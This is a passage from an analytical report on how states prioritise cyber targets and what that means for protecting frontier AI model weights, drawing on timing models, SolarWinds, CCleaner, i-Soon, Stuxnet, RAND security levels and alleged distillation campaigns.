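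*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)]

where *G*(*T*) is the average gain when the state does use it, and *w* discounts the future. Axelrod and Iliev set *w* at 0.9, so a gain next year counts for 90% of the same gain today.

Using the tool therefore carries an expected loss of *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, even if deploying it costs nothing. *P* − *S* is how much using the tool raises the chance of losing it, and *wV* is what the tool would have been worth next year. A sensible state uses the tool only when today's stakes exceed that expected loss.

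Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die rolled each year to set the stakes from 1 to 6. With persistence of 0.8 and stealth of 0.4, the tool is worth 5.77 under the best policy, and using it gives up about 2.1 in expected future value. The state should therefore hold it back on a 1 or a 2 and use it on anything higher. If persistence is only 0.1 and stealth is 0.05, the tool will probably soon be worthless anyway, so the state should use it on any roll. High stealth also favours early use, because the state will probably still have the tool afterwards.

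The threshold rises further when a few events matter far more than the rest, as is common in international affairs. Suppose the die's six faces represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and a tool never expires unused but has only a one-in-ten chance of surviving each use. By the same equation, the state should wait for the 32, which comes up on average once in six years. With the ordinary die, it would use the same tool on a 5 or a 6. Criminals who sell stolen card details face much the same stakes every year, so they gain nothing by waiting.

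Some evidence suggests that unused flaws last. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that only 3–5% of flaws in two popular browsers were rediscovered independently over three years, which puts persistence close to 1. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a later RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, found an average life of 6.9 years for the zero-days in one private collection. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and perhaps unusual, and CFR notes that about a quarter of such flaws last less than 18 months. All these figures predate AI models that find flaws in bulk. Such models should lower persistence and give states a reason to use their stocks sooner.

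The case histories in *Timing of cyber conflict* are weaker support. Everyday Chinese espionage, for example, used tools when the stakes were only moderate and the model might seem to recommend waiting. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected the tools to expire soon, or expected careless victims not to notice. Either may be true, but anyone can choose such assumptions afterwards to fit what a state did. They also apply their reasoning to an economic weapon, China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, and conclude that China acted too early, so even by their account states don't always follow the model.

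Axelrod and Iliev's model follows one target through time, but it also applies to a tool that works on many targets, such as a flaw in a popular browser. A state that uses the flaw on the parts maker may no longer have it when it wants to attack the prized target. The parts maker is therefore unlikely to meet the state's best tools and can learn little from its own experience about what they can do. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their own vulnerability by "what one sees when the stakes are low or moderate". Good monitoring still helps, because a victim that notices intrusions reduces an attacker's stealth, which makes the attacker more likely to lose a good tool by using it. If the stakes are high enough, though, the state will accept that risk.

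### Mass attacks and targeted ones

Ordinary internet crime shows a similar divide. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) tries to explain why so few internet users come to harm when so many neglect basic security. Herley argues that attackers choose between two kinds of attack. In a *scalable* attack, such as spam, doubling the number of victims raises the cost by much less than double. A *targeted* attack takes some effort for each victim, so doubling the number of victims doubles the cost.

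Mass email reaches far more people for the same money than attacks that require work on each target. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign cost as much as it earned, the same money would have paid for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 people, or about one person for every 900,000 emails.

An attacker's takings are the number of people attacked, times the share who fall for it, times the average value of each victim. To match a mass attacker who reaches *R* times as many people, a targeted attacker needs

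(ratio of success rates) × (ratio of values per victim) ≥ *R*

Personal attention raises an attack's success rate, but often not by enough to make up for reaching fewer people. In one experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a personalised one, 4.5 times as many. To match a mass attacker who reaches 100,000 times as many people, a targeted attacker would still need each victim to be worth over 22,000 times as much. A higher success rate can make up more of the difference when the mass attack hardly ever works, as with spam that sells pills, but Herley thinks that competing on success rate alone is a poor business.

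Targeted attacks are worthwhile only when a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can identify them. For example, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, and a careful thief would ignore everyone else. Most users escape targeted attacks because attacking them isn't worth the effort, regardless of how good their security is.

States don't have to make a profit, so Herley's break-even calculations don't directly apply to them. An agency can lose money on every operation for decades if its government values the results. But like a profit-seeking attacker, it has limited specialist time, and its choices depend on whether it can see a target's value. The allocation model assumed the state knew each target's value, but a real company with a very valuable secret may go unnoticed for years. Frontier AI developers can't expect much protection from obscurity, since they publish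 their models' test scores to attract customers.

### What the next attack costs

In the allocation model, the state pays for every unit of effort, as if each attack started from scratch. But states reuse their tools, so, as RAND stresses, the marginal cost of an attack (the cost of carrying out one more) is far below its full cost. This seriously weakens the model's claim that low-value targets get no attention.

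Suppose that tools the state already owns give it 5 free units of effort against every target. It still spends nothing extra on the parts maker, but now has a one-in-three chance of robbing it, since 5/(5 + 10) = 1/3. Against the prized target, where it was already spending 88, its chance rises only from 0.90 to 0.91. Such tools most improve a state's chances against the targets it cares about least, which is why it would send a false login page to a parts maker at all.

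How much a state saves by reusing a tool depends on the tool. If a flaw is already public, a state can try it on thousands of companies that may have forgotten to fix it, without worrying about keeping it secret. Using a zero-day again may take little extra money, but the expected loss of future use that Axelrod and Iliev describe can still be high, because each attack may expose the flaw. Reuse doesn't help much with an insider, or with months of research into one company's systems. And after a tool gives the attackers access, someone still has to find the valuable files and make sense of them.

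Being a low priority for a state therefore gives a target some protection against expensive attacks but very little against cheap ones, which are the ones ordinary security handles best. If the parts maker made its defence ten times as strong, its risk from the free tools would fall from 33% to about 5%, because the state would still have no reason to add effort of its own. The same improvement only about halved the risk to the prized target.

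## Do known campaigns show the same attackers spending unequally?

Public evidence rarely shows what a state spent on one victim, but it sometimes shows how many victims an attacker could have reached and how many it pursued. The clearest cases are *supply-chain attacks*, where the attacker tampers with a product that many organisations install. Breaking into the supplier takes about the same effort however many customers it has. Reaching each customer then takes almost no extra effort, and the attacker has to decide which ones its people should spend time on.

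### SolarWinds

Companies and government agencies use SolarWinds' Orion program to monitor their networks. In 2020 hackers hid a backdoor (a secret way in) inside Orion's updates. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the hackers had been in the company's systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into the product. SolarWinds sent out the tainted updates between March and June 2020, and the backdoor went unnoticed until the end of the year.

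Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the updates. The company estimates that the attackers used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100 of them, or less than 0.56%. The *Joint Statement* (2021) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and other agencies also reports that the attackers pursued far fewer than 18,000 customers, including fewer than ten federal agencies. The White House later counted nine agencies and about 100 companies.

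The attackers could not have reached all 18,000 customers, because some never installed the update and others ran Orion on a server without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. If only a quarter were reachable, the share pursued would rise to about 2%. The government's count may also include victims whom the attackers reached in other ways. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021), the chairman cited a press report that put these at as many as 30% of the victims. With either correction, the attackers still left the great majority of customers alone.

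The SUNBURST attackers began choosing which victims to pursue with very little information. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) explains that the backdoor lay dormant for about two weeks, then looked up web addresses containing the coded name of the victim's internal network. The attackers' server could tell it to keep waiting, open a channel for detailed commands, or switch itself off permanently. Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* adds that the attackers could also see which security products the victim used. Even so, Netresec suspects that they picked one company because its network name, WincoreWindows.local, made it look like part of Microsoft, which suggests that a state can misjudge what a target is worth.

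Each victim the attackers pursued took far more work. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) estimates that they spent about a month selecting victims and preparing tools and servers for them. They used different file names and web addresses on each machine, so that finding one intrusion would not easily lead a victim to the others. Kevin Mandia, head of the security company FireEye, which was also a victim, told the senators that the attackers stole credentials first and then went after particular people's emails and documents, "almost like they have collection requirements".

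Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the same hearing that the evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. He also said that Microsoft had analysed all the engineering steps it had seen and concluded that "at least 1,000 very skilled, capable engineers" had worked on them. That matches the headcount in RAND's definition of a top-priority operation (OC5), but Microsoft inferred the number from the attackers' work, and Smith's statement didn't break it down. Microsoft also had some reason to portray the attackers as formidable, since they had broken into its customers' accounts. Senator Ron Wyden complained that the hearing might leave the public thinking nobody could have stopped them.

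Even if Smith's figure is right, a thousand engineers for about 100 victims is ten per victim, the number of people in an OC3 criminal syndicate. Many of those engineers must have worked on the backdoor that all the victims shared. RAND's unit of one operation against one target fits this campaign badly. Counted as a single operation, SolarWinds looks like OC5, but most of its victims faced a much smaller effort, though one backed by a state's infrastructure.

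The same group also used methods that took far less effort. Mandia said that, apart from the Orion backdoor, the group most often got in by *password spraying*, which means trying common or already stolen passwords on many accounts. This is perhaps the best evidence in the case that one attacker spends effort unequally, because the group took more than a year to prepare the backdoor.

### CCleaner and Notepad++

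In 2017 attackers hid malware in the installer for CCleaner, a program for tidying up personal computers, and 2.27 million users installed the tainted version. Avast, the security company that had just bought CCleaner's maker, later recovered the attackers' database. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) reports that 1,646,536 computers had contacted the attackers' server, which sent a second piece of malware to 40 of them.

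| Campaign | Reached | Pursued further | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, by downloads | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers | About 0.56%, or 1 in 180 |
| CCleaner, by installations | 2.27 million computers | 40 computers | 0.0018%, or 1 in 57,000 |
| CCleaner, by contact with the server | 1,646,536 computers | 40 computers | 0.0024%, or 1 in 41,000 |

The CCleaner shares are so small partly because they count computers rather than organisations. Most of those computers presumably belonged to households with no secrets a spy would want. The attackers were really choosing among the company networks that included one of the 1.6 million machines, and the published figures don't show how many such networks there were.

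Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, found a list on the attackers' server of organisations chosen for the second stage, including Cisco. Judging by the logs, the attackers changed this list as they saw which companies' computers were connecting to the server. The two corporations with the most affected machines were missing from the final version, and Avast thinks the attackers removed them once the malware had reached them. The attackers also considered internet providers and hosting companies, which could have led them to further victims. A company could therefore become a target because an employee had installed a clean-up program, a possibility that the allocation model in the previous section left out.

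The campaign seems to have needed few people to run. Someone logged in to the main server 83 times, mostly on weekdays, which made Avast suspect that this was somebody's day job. One task was to rebuild a database that had crashed, probably because the server had run out of disk space. Before rebuilding it, the attackers saved its data on a second server, where Avast later found it.

The attackers may not have seriously wanted all 40 machines. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) describes a tool for recording keystrokes that the attackers had installed on four computers at CCleaner's maker. Avast believes the attackers intended to use it on customers too, but found it on none of the customers' machines. It could not tell whether the attackers planned to go further against all 40, a few or none. Avast thinks the Chinese hacking group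 Axiom was probably responsible, though the evidence of a government's involvement is weaker than for SolarWinds.

In a more recent campaign, the attackers chose their targets before infecting anyone. They had broken into the hosting server of Notepad++, a popular text editor, and from June 2025 they intercepted update requests and sent selected users to a malicious version. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three affected organisations by early December 2025, and that the victims he had spoken to had interests in East Asia. *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security centre, WASOC, repeats an attribution of the campaign to a Chinese group called Lotus Blossom.

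Three is only the number one researcher had heard of, so it can't be used to calculate a fraction like those in the table. The SolarWinds attackers put their backdoor on thousands of networks they never used, and any of those customers might have found it. The Notepad++ attackers redirected only selected users, which suits a state that wants only a few victims because it leaves no malware with everyone else. If more attackers work this way, outsiders will less often learn how many victims they passed over.

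### The price of an inbox

None of these cases includes prices, but the US Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment*, made public in March 2025, alleges that the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon charged China's security ministries between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it successfully hacked. No court had tested the allegations when prosecutors published them.

The lowest price equals RAND's budget ceiling for an operation by a single professional (OC2), and the highest is well within the budget for OC3. The $10 million ceiling for one routine state operation (OC4) would pay for between 133 and 1,000 inboxes. Prices are only a rough guide to cost because they have to cover profit and failed attempts, but these sums are small for a state.

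i-Soon had more than 100 employees at times, about as many people as RAND assigns to one routine operation. It worked for at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. If it had served them all at once, each would have had two or three people.

i-Soon's usual method resembled the attack on the machine-parts company at the beginning of this report. Staff sent messages with links to fake sign-in pages, and i-Soon's rules told them to chat with the victim first and never to send messages in batches. i-Soon also advertised an "arsenal" of zero-days, but prosecutors describe many attacks that didn't need them.

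Some phishing attempts went to targets that Chinese intelligence must have valued highly. In 2017, staff at the contractor i-Soon sent fake sign-in links to more than 100 email accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which collects military intelligence for the Pentagon, but the attempt failed. The next year, a former employee tried the same on about 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce and its trade agency. That also failed, partly because the trade agency required a second proof of identity besides the password. Another Chinese state team may have been working much harder on the same agencies, or the contractor may have just tried in case it worked.

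i-Soon often did try its luck, stealing data first and looking for a buyer afterwards. It offered emails from the New York State Assembly to several branches of the Ministry of State Security. When people in the scheme offered access to inboxes at a large American religious organisation, at least one agency showed further interest and gave them direction. In that case a cheap theft seems to have raised the target's priority, whereas the allocation model has priority come first and spending follow.

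The bureaus also sometimes acted independently of one another. The state may therefore have dozens of target lists, each with its own budget, and an organisation that is a low priority in Beijing could be at the top of a provincial bureau's list. That bureau might still have the resources to compromise only one or two of the organisation's inboxes.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known candidate for the expensive end of the range. Security researchers discovered the malware in 2010, after it had sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged involvement. RAND counts the Iranian nuclear programme among the organisations that suffered a severe breach despite investing heavily in security.

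The attackers used four zero-days in Microsoft Windows and two stolen certificates, which made their software look like it came from trusted companies. Symantec, a security company that analyzed the code, estimated in 2011 that five to ten core developers had spent about six months writing it, not counting testers and managers. Symantec later found an earlier version circulating by 2007, with signs that work had begun in 2005.

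The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the malware in. Reporters have linked the operation to an agent working for Dutch intelligence. In 2019 they described him as an Iranian engineer, but in 2024 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* identified a Dutch one. The malware spread beyond the plant to roughly 100,000 computers by September 2010, but it released its destructive code only where it found industrial equipment arranged like that at Natanz.

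Nobody has published an official cost. *De Volkskrant* reported a figure of more than $1 billion, which would put the operation at RAND's ceiling for OC5. The programming alone would have cost far less, about $1.7 million for ten developers working for six months at $333,000 per person-year (the rate worked out earlier for a three-year OC5 operation). If the reported figure is even roughly right, most of the difference must have gone to years of intelligence work, testing and human access, which a company can't see by studying the code. Symantec's estimate of ten developers and Microsoft's of a thousand engineers both come from studying code, so neither reliably measures a whole operation.

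Stuxnet was also sabotage rather than theft, and the states behind it were not the one that hired i-Soon. The two cases show how widely state operations differ in size. They don't show that either China or the United States runs both large and small operations, although it would be surprising if neither did.

### Counting a state's operations

Figures for whole programmes avoid the problem of picking famous cases. The best-known is the *Washington Post*'s count of 231 American operations in 2011, which came from a leaked budget document. This count is compatible with RAND's judgment that the most capable states can run more than 100 routine operations (OC4) a year. If all 231 had been that large, they would have needed 23,100 people and up to $2.3 billion. But the count is just as compatible with 20 operations of that size and 211 small ones.

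The *Post* also reported that nearly three-quarters of the 231 operations, or about 170, were against top-priority targets, such as Iran, Russia, China and North Korea. At the OC5 ceiling of $1 billion each, those would have cost $170 billion, so the great majority must have cost much less. Evidently, a government doesn't spend $1 billion on every operation against a top-priority target. Part of the reason is that a country can be a top priority while most of the offices and companies inside it are not.

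Dividing a budget by a number of operations cannot show whether spending was unequal. The Department of Defense's $3.7 billion for 2020, divided by 231 operations, gives an average of $16 million, somewhat above the OC4 ceiling. The average would be the same if one operation cost $1 billion and the other 230 cost $11.7 million each. The two figures are also nine years apart and cover different organisations. The department spent another $2.6 billion on cyber training, and RAND notes that the spy agencies planned to place millions of "implants", physical or digital footholds in other people's equipment. Such spending supports many operations, and no public document divides it among them.

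RAND's estimate that states run only a handful of top-priority operations therefore still rests on expert judgment. The public totals make a large number implausible, but we can't tell from them whether the number is two a year or ten.

### Cases that never surface

The SolarWinds campaign was discovered because the attackers chose to break into FireEye, a company that investigates break-ins. FireEye assigned almost 100 people to the investigation, nearly all of them with years of experience. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that they examined the Orion server only after exhausting every other lead, and then had to search more than a million lines of low-level code to find the backdoor. Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, thought that without FireEye the operation might still have been running at the time of the hearing.

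The public record probably leaves out many of the best operations, because most victims could not detect them. This would make top-priority operations look rarer than they are. As an invented example, suppose a state runs 100 routine and five top-priority operations a year, and outsiders discover 20% of the routine ones and 2% of the top-priority ones. They would learn of 20 routine operations a year but only one top-priority operation in ten years. The record would then show 200 routine operations for every top-priority one, when the true ratio is 20 to 1.

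Publicity biases the evidence in the other direction. Investigators and reporters write far more about spectacular campaigns than about failed phishing pages. Supply-chain attacks are also unusually easy to study once found, because the attackers leave traces with so many customers. Campaigns that began with only a handful of victims can't produce a fraction like one in 180, so the cases best suited to this test were always likely to show strong selection.

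The SolarWinds attackers may have ignored most customers because they had no interest in them, or because each extra victim might have exposed the backdoor. Microsoft found that they kept their second-stage tools separate from the backdoor, apparently because they considered it too valuable to lose, and Mandia thought they cared more about staying hidden than about completing the mission. If each active intrusion had an independent 1% chance of exposing the campaign, 100 intrusions would give a 63% chance of exposure and 500 would give more than 99%, so even attackers with unlimited staff would have had to limit how many victims they pursued.

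Caution explains why the attackers pursued so few victims, but not how they chose them. To choose, they needed some ranking of the targets, and Mandia's observation that the group comes back for the same people and similar documents after defenders expel it suggests that the ranking is fairly stable. A customer they passed over for lack of interest is safe from them until its value to them changes, but one they passed over only out of caution could be next once they have a stealthier tool or expect to lose the backdoor anyway.

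The attackers' own commands are partial evidence of which victims interested them. Eckels and colleagues suggest that the attackers could use the off switch when a victim was of no interest or when they had finished with it. If they left a backdoor waiting, they could still use it later. The attackers also stopped adding the backdoor to new versions of Orion in June 2020. Microsoft reads this as a sign that they had found enough interesting targets, although stopping also reduced the risk of detection.

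## Why would a developer's place on the target list set the protection it needs?

The SolarWinds attackers had a way into thousands of networks and pursued about a hundred. If states choose among AI developers in the same way, a developer's protection should depend on how they rank it as well as on how strong they are. The argument has four steps:

1. A target meets the operations that a state mounts against it, not everything the state has.
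2. Operations by the same state differ greatly in size.
3. Defences that stop a small operation can fail against a large one.
4. The protection a developer needs therefore depends on its place on each capable state's list of targets, and the state that would mount the largest operation against it decides the level.

A target almost certainly faces individual operations rather than a state's full resources, since people working on one case can't work on another. But it may face several operations, either from different states or from offices of one state that keep separate target lists, as i-Soon's customers apparently did.

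The evidence that operations differ in size is good for smaller operations, because prosecutors have published i-Soon's prices. It is weaker for very large operations, because the estimate that there are a handful of them rests on expert judgment.

Experts disagree most about whether the difference in size matters to a well-defended target. RAND found eight attack methods that are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a developer that plans only for criminals may have no defense against those methods. There is no such clear gap between a state's routine operations (OC4) and its top-priority ones (OC5). Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker. If they are right, a developer that has reached SL3 can ignore its place on the target list. Others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation,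 in which case a developer at the top of the list can't get the protection it needs. A developer's place on the list is a useful guide to the protection it needs only if the truth lies between these views. That seems likely, but no public test has settled it.

A developer that prepares only for the state with the largest budget could still lose its weights to a smaller state with a different speciality. One state may be good at recruiting engineers and another at finding software flaws, and RAND stresses that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others. Planning for the most demanding state works on RAND's scale because the levels are cumulative, but real states' capabilities don't always build on one another in this way.

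### Two companies facing the same state

Suppose a state is interested in two companies. One makes translation software that the state would quite like to have, so it mounts one routine operation. The other has an unreleased model that does much of the company's AI research. That model is among the few targets the state wants most, so it mounts a top-priority operation to get it.

Both companies are choosing between four independent layers of defence and eight, the numbers RAND recommends for SL4 and SL5. As in the earlier example, the routine operation has a 50% chance of defeating each layer and the top-priority operation has a 70% chance.

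| Company | Chance of theft with four layers | With eight layers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation company (routine operation) | 6.3% | 0.4% | 5.9 points |
| Research company (top-priority operation) | 24.0% | 5.8% | 18.2 points |

If a theft would cost either company $10 billion, the four extra layers save the translation company about $590 million on average and the research company about $1.8 billion. If the layers cost $1 billion, only the research company should buy them. The state's capability is the same in both cases, so a threat model that recorded only that capability would lead one of the companies to the wrong decision.

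Now suppose the translation model turns out to be good at something dangerous, so a theft would do $40 billion of damage to people outside the company on top of the company's own loss. The extra layers would then prevent an average of $2.9 billion in damage, well above their $1 billion cost, even though the state wants the model no more than before.

The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong. A developer's place on the list affects the likelihood of a theft, but the harm a theft would cause determines how low that likelihood should be.

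### Attacker interest and public harm

People often merge these two inputs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, defines the attacker as a top-priority operation by one of the most capable institutions. But it leaves each developer to decide which models need SL5, using capability thresholds the developer sets. A developer could therefore follow the draft without assessing how much any state wants a particular model.

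Basing protection on a developer's place on the target list does little damage when the most dangerous models are also the most wanted. A model that is very good at finding software flaws, for example, would attract spies and also endanger the public. But what an attacker gains from a theft is not a measure of what everyone else loses. *AI Security Priorities* lists several of these losses separately, including harm to the developer's business, the loss of its country's technological lead, and misuse of a copy without safeguards. Banerjee considers the thief's gain in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post Banerjee describes as hastily written. A state would probably make no money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer could run it more cheaply. The state would gain more from a model that nobody outside the developer can use yet, especially one that speeds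 up AI research.

The table gives an invented example of each combination. "Harm" here means harm to people outside the company. It doesn't include the company's lost profits, which the company has its own reasons to worry about.

| | Theft would do little public harm | Theft would do great public harm |
|---|---|---|
| **A leading state badly wants the weights** | A model that runs car factories unusually cheaply, which the state wants for its own carmakers | An unreleased model that speeds up AI research and finds flaws in critical software |
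| **A leading state hardly wants the weights** | Last year's chatbot, now that free models are just as good | A biology model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, when the state already has experts who can |

The maker of the car-factory model might face a very large operation, and could sensibly spend a lot to resist it. But if the maker decided to accept the risk, the public would have little reason to object.

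The biology model is the harder case for the argument, because the state's list suggests that modest protection would be enough. Other attackers may want the model much more than the state does. RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, so a system at SL3 would probably stop most of their attempts, but that is weak assurance when a single theft could lead to mass deaths. The state might also steal the weights with little effort and pass them on, much as i-Soon stole data and then looked for buyers.

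The harm also depends on who the thief is. In *Implications of the AI security gap* (2025), a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research points out that the leading cyber powers don't want terrorists to have the most powerful AI, and might guard a stolen model from their own adversaries. Banerjee also thinks a state would be unlikely to publish stolen weights, because revealing the theft would harm its diplomatic relations. So the thief that is hardest to stop may not be the one that would do the most damage. But a state could still use the model in secret for mass surveillance or weapons development, and each stolen copy gives other thieves another place to steal it from.

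None of this establishes what a developer owes the public, and someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. RAND's security levels match defences to the operations they should resist, and RAND says explicitly that the levels don't imply what outcomes are required. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise address only what an organisation would probably need if it wanted, or others expected it, to protect something against a given attacker.

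RAND thinks organisations can reasonably set their own security requirements when they are mainly responsible for their own economic well-being, but sees a problem when a failure would affect society. In the translation company's case, the extra layers would cost $1 billion and prevent $2.9 billion in expected damage. The company would bear only $590 million of that damage, so on commercial grounds it would decline to pay for the layers, however much it knew about the state's target list.

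### Repeated attempts

Each company in the example faced one operation. Suppose instead that a developer faces 20 routine operations over several years, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. The research company, which had four layers and faced a top-priority operation, had only a 24% chance of losing its weights.

To cut the total risk to 5%, the developer would have to reduce each operation's chance of success to about 0.26%. If each layer stops half of the operations that reach it, that takes nine layers, one more than RAND recommends for SL5. A developer could therefore need something like SL5 even if no state mounted a top-priority operation against it.

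It matters who makes the 20 attempts. If one state made them all within a year, it would spend up to $200 million on a single company and use perhaps a fifth of the routine operations it can run in that time. That state would be treating the company as a high priority and splitting one large effort into parts. The argument about target lists still holds in this case, provided that the developer counts the state's total effort.

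But 20 attempts could also come from five states that each try once a year for four years, even if none of them cares much about the developer. If the developer planned only for the most demanding of the five, it would prepare for one routine operation a year and badly underestimate its risk. It has to add up the attempts from every attacker that has it on a target list.

The 64% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but they are not, because they all face the same defences. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company has a hidden weakness that every operation would find, and a 95% chance that it has no weakness. Then 20 operations would have the same 5% chance of success as one. Real developers presumably fall between this extreme and full independence, though attackers who learn from each failure could do better than they would with independent attempts. Defenders can learn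 too, and Banerjee suggests that a thief might get only one chance because the developer would tighten its security afterwards, but would not be surprised if the thief got many.

Time also limits the number of attempts that matter, because weights lose value as other developers catch up. If a model stays ahead for only one year, the five states get five attempts at it, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%.

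### Several companies with the same technology

A state that wants a powerful model may not care which company it comes from. Suppose five companies hold equivalent weights and the state attacks all of them. If each has an independent 90% chance of stopping the attack, the chance that all five do is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. The state therefore has a 41% chance of stealing the weights from at least one company, even though each company's own risk is only 10%.

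| Companies that raise their chance of holding out to 99% | Chance that all five hold out |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| One | 65% |
| Four | 86% |
| Five | 95% |

The company that improves first cuts its own risk from 10% to 1%, but the state's chance of getting the technology falls only from 41% to 35%. Even perfect security at that company would lower the state's chance only to 34%. The benefit could be smaller still, because the state might move its people to the other four companies. And if the state attacks only the weakest company, its chance of getting the technology doesn't fall until all five have improved.

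A company may rank low on the target list because the state has found an easier way to get the same thing. If that easier target becomes harder to attack, the company could move to the top of the list without having changed. This is a serious objection to letting each developer's place on the list set its protection, and a careful company would therefore watch its rivals' security as well as its own. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem far apart in security at present, judging by the reviews Faisal describes.

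However, the calculation depends on the companies' weights being equivalent. If one company's model is six months ahead of every other, attackers can steal a model that capable only from that company during those six months. *Implications of the AI security gap* estimates that if AI reached general human-level ability soon, other Western and perhaps Chinese groups would very likely build their own within a year of the first. On that view, the leading company's security matters greatly to the rest of the world for about a year, and much less after that unless the others are secure too.

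Attackers can also steal model weights from a developer's suppliers. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk published on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an American fighter aircraft with more than $50 billion of intellectual property behind it. China stole many of the plans by targeting less secure companies in the project and using them to reach others. The government had strong reasons to protect the aircraft but could not protect every contractor. If a developer has a 99% chance of resisting an attack but a data-centre operator with the same weights has only a 90% chance, the chance that the weights stay safe is about 89%. This is why the SL4 and SL5 measures extend to suppliers.

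### Stealing know-how instead of weights

A state may gain more from stealing a developer's research methods than from stealing its model weights. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, stolen weights give a thief one model, but the thief can apply a stolen training method to several generations of models and adapt it to local equipment. They conclude that some research insights are, in certain respects, more strategically valuable than any single model, because they help the thief build frontier AI as well as use it.

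Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and helped turn raw language models into usable assistants. Someone who had stolen the idea before its publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on, even though the theft would not have given them a finished model to run.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell by roughly two-thirds each year. If a thief stole everything behind one year's improvement, a $300 million training run would cost them about $100 million.

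That is only useful to a thief who also has the other $100 million, the chips, the data and the engineers. A poorer state might get more from finished weights, or might sell the method to someone who could use it. Methods also go out of date, and some give an advantage for only weeks because other researchers discover them independently.

Stealing a model's weights probably gives a thief only a little of the developer's know-how. Banerjee argues that weights reveal the model's architecture and little else about how the developer built it, unless the model was trained on the developer's internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model. Banerjee also notes that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the research secrets too.

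A developer's weights can therefore rank higher or lower on a state's target list than its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. This applies the argument about priority to each asset separately. But a state that can't get the weights may turn to the methods, which are much easier to steal.

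### Copying a model through its answers

*Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. A rival can do it by asking a competitor's model millions of questions and training on the answers, without access to the weights.

The American government has accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. The most detailed accusation is in a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, starting by late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy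 and say it significantly shortened their development and reduced their training costs.

According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through several routes at once, including cloud providers and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and automatically switched to another route when a developer blocked one. The companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among their staff.

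The alleged targets fit the idea that an attacker wants the technology more than any one company's version of it. The agencies list 12 models that they say DeepSeek distilled, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and describe Chinese companies trying to take the best features of each American model. The dates in this account aren't quite consistent. The data supposedly helped to train R1, among other models, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. Some of the data can only have gone into later versions.

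Distillation also appears quick. The agencies say Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so Moonshot must have collected the data within about three months.

China rejects the accusations. When the White House made a similar charge in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", as PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reports. The developers, who are hardly neutral either, have published some figures. Anthropic blamed Chinese labs for 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare.

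Asking that many questions need not be expensive. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), 16 million exchanges would use 32 billion tokens. RAND's 2024 estimate for the cost of running a model has an upper limit of half a cent per thousand tokens, which would bring the total to $160,000. Customers pay more than the running cost, but even at ten times that cost they would pay $1.6 million, well within the budget of a single routine state operation. The copier must then pay to train its own model on the answers.

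This is weak evidence about any state's list of targets. The agencies say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government ordered or paid for what they did. But a government that mainly wants a strong domestic AI industry has less reason to steal weights if its companies can get similar results themselves through distillation. In the allocation model described earlier, distillation lowers the value of the weights to the state, and therefore the effort it would put into stealing them.

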